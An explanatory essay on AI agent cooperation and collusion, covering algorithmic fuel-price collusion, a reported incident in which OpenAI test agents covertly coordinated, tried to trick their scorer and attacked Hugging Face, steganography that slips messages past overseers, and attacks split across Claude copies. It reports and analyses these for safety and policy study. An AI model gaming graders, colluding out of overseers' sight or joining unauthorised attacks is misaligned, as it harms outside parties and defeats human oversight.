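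The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hammond and colleagues' figure of 28% for markets with two stations comes from a 2020 draft, and the figure in Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft is 38%. In that later draft, prices in those markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without communicating, because they respond to each other so quickly. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €500 each. One cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts half of its rival's customers. It now sells 7,500 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents and earns €600. If the rival takes a week to match the cut, the first station earns an extra €700 before both drop to €400 a day. If the rival's software matches the cut within five minutes, the first station earns only about 35 cents extra. Faster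 matching has the same effect as raising *d* in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the next round comes sooner.

The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. Where all the stations in a market had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the 2021 draft, margins began to increase only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which suggests that the algorithms had to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

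The researchers say they know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law. Competition law mostly targets firms that communicate to fix prices. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not violate the law in most countries, even if the result for customers is the same as under price-fixing. A regulator that read the private messages in Anthropic's experiment would have found an agreement, but there was none after Anthropic removed the messaging channel.

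### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these findings from six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

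Mistakes in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents given these tasks tried to trick the program that scored them, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

They organized themselves well. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active. Recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their runs to try experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. The group also developed signals such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to keep members from interfering with one another's work, although conflicts still broke out at times. Researchers in cooperative AI hope to encourage informal institutions like these, which might have helped the three agents that fought over Anthropic's program.

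Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. These agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". The LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* quotes its description of an agent that refused to take part after concluding that the attack was malicious.

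We can't tell from that 90% how ordinary agents would behave. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the message board were usually already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says the models ran with reduced safeguards.

It is also unclear how much more dangerous cooperation made them. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved some things no agent could have done alone, but it never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied. In an authorized Anthropic experiment, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. But the group searched more widely, and in the parts of the code searched under both approaches, both found flaws at similar rates for the same effort.

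### Training for teamwork and training against rivals

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) reports that OpenAI partly blames the attack on training in which agents learn to work under a coordinating agent. Such training is useful when a company has set up the team, but an agent that learns to accept work from other agents may also abandon its own task for one that an unauthorized group gives it.

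Training agents to resist exploitation by other agents carries the opposite danger. They may cling to their goals, resist correction and start fights they could have avoided. This kind of training contributed to dishonesty in the simulated vending business. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a team creates other problems. An agent could earn more by claiming credit for a teammate's work, or by hiding its own work so that nobody else can claim it.

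Anderson calls some of his claims about the incident somewhat speculative. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, so OpenAI's explanation still needs independent support. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though less seriously. He thinks it would help to know whether Anthropic used similar training.

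The tradeoff is severe if developers can adjust only how readily an agent goes along with a group. Suppose an agent receives 100 good proposals and three harmful ones. Joining a good one does 1 unit of good, and joining a harmful one does 40 units of harm. An agent that joins them all does 100 units of good and 120 of harm, so it would do better to refuse them all. But an agent that judges each proposal correctly 90% of the time does, on average, 90 units of good and only 12 of harm. Improving an agent's judgement therefore matters more than adjusting its deference.

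Some tests suggest that such judgement can improve. Anthropic tested whether agents could detect that one of four sources was lying. In another test, each member of a group knew something the others didn't, and the group had to avoid settling on the answer that their shared information wrongly favoured. An agent that became more suspicious might do better on the first test but worse on the second. Mythos 5 did best on both. It made the right decision about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, and its groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. However, these tests concerned facts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already recognized that they were doing wrong.

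### Skills for everyone or for a clique?

Dafoe and colleagues' main reply to these worries is that large gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm when many people share them. Those who cooperate gain by definition, while outsiders only sometimes lose. Gains in coercive skill also tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both take lessons won't necessarily win more often. But two negotiators who both learn to find better deals can both benefit.

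The petrol market shows how this might work. Suppose 1,000 motorists each buy 100 litres a month, and their AI agents jointly promise all their business for the next month to whichever station makes the best offer. At a margin of 8 cents a litre, the winner earns €8,000. Its rival can match the price five minutes later, but the customers are already committed, so undercutting is profitable again now that the buyers cooperate too.

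This helps only if the outsiders have capable agents and can organize in time. Poor customers may not meet those conditions, and future generations can't. The cancelling argument is also weaker when coercion destroys things instead of just moving money. Dafoe and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them have become more cautious with one another. But a single failure of deterrence could cause more destruction than decades of caution prevented.

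They also appeal to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. Still, a large empire can cooperate well internally while exploiting the people it conquers.

A more practical suggestion is to prioritise skills that are hard to misuse. Dafoe and colleagues propose trusted mediators, hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, and norms against lying. They also think ordinary talk may favour cooperation over coercion, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good. This option protects the agents using the channel, but it did not protect the customers in Anthropic's game, who could not ignore the prices the sellers had agreed on.

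### Keeping agreements visible

People could require agents to negotiate in plain language and keep records that an auditor can read. This would have exposed the agreement in the first version of Anthropic's game. It would also let a principal see what her agent had promised on her behalf.

Agents might hide messages inside harmless-looking text, a practice called *steganography*. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 managed 18%, and GPT-2 could not do it at all. All three models are now very old, and the trend suggests that newer ones could be better at it. Rewording each message before delivering it might destroy a hidden code, but researchers have found that watermarks, a closely related technique, survive rewording surprisingly well.

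Visibility can even help a cartel. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes immediately so that motorists can find the cheapest fuel. The government introduced the rule partly out of concern about collusion, but the same data lets pricing software track every rival's prices. Contracts between agents may therefore be safer in a record that regulators can inspect but competitors can't. Prices are harder to hide from competitors, because customers need to see them.

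### Testing groups as well as single models

A group of AIs can be dangerous even if each one seems safe. Anderson describes hackers who split an attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so no single task revealed the plan. He also cites research showing that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that doesn't.

Developers still mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson found only two exceptions in the safety reports that accompany new models, Vending-Bench Arena and some basic group tests of Claude Opus 5. He also recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably one from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

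Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them. A test could reveal a program that punishes every price cut to keep prices high. But an honest competitor also matches a rival's lower price. The regulator can tell the difference in a simulation because it knows the sellers' costs. If the wholesale price is 10 and eight sellers all charge 16, something is wrong. Sellers' costs are often private in a real market.

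If developers also train a model against a grader that penalizes collusion, but collusion still earns more, the model may learn to hide it. Anderson warns that adding another AI grader won't solve this. Developers would need to keep some tests out of training and make honest competition more rewarding than collusion.

### How far can the two be separated?

Technical methods can separate agreement from coercion fairly well in simple cases. A platform can refuse to enforce any commitment that the other side hasn't accepted, which blocks the threat to delete B's records but allows payment on delivery. This rule works less well when one side accepts under pressure, or when an agent can carry out a threat without using the platform.

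Collusion is much harder to separate from useful cooperation by limiting what agents can do, because two agents need the same skills to end a ruinous lawsuit as to end a price war that benefits customers. The difference is in how the agreement affects people outside it, and the agents may have no information about those people. Rules can help by specifying which agents may communicate, who can inspect their agreements and which markets must stay competitive. For example, a company could let its own agents share everything but forbid them to discuss prices with a competitor's agents.

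Agents must also be disposed to follow such rules when breaking them would help their group. The field has worked mainly on capabilities, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could already communicate, divide up work and recognize that what they were doing was wrong. Being better at any of these would not have stopped them.
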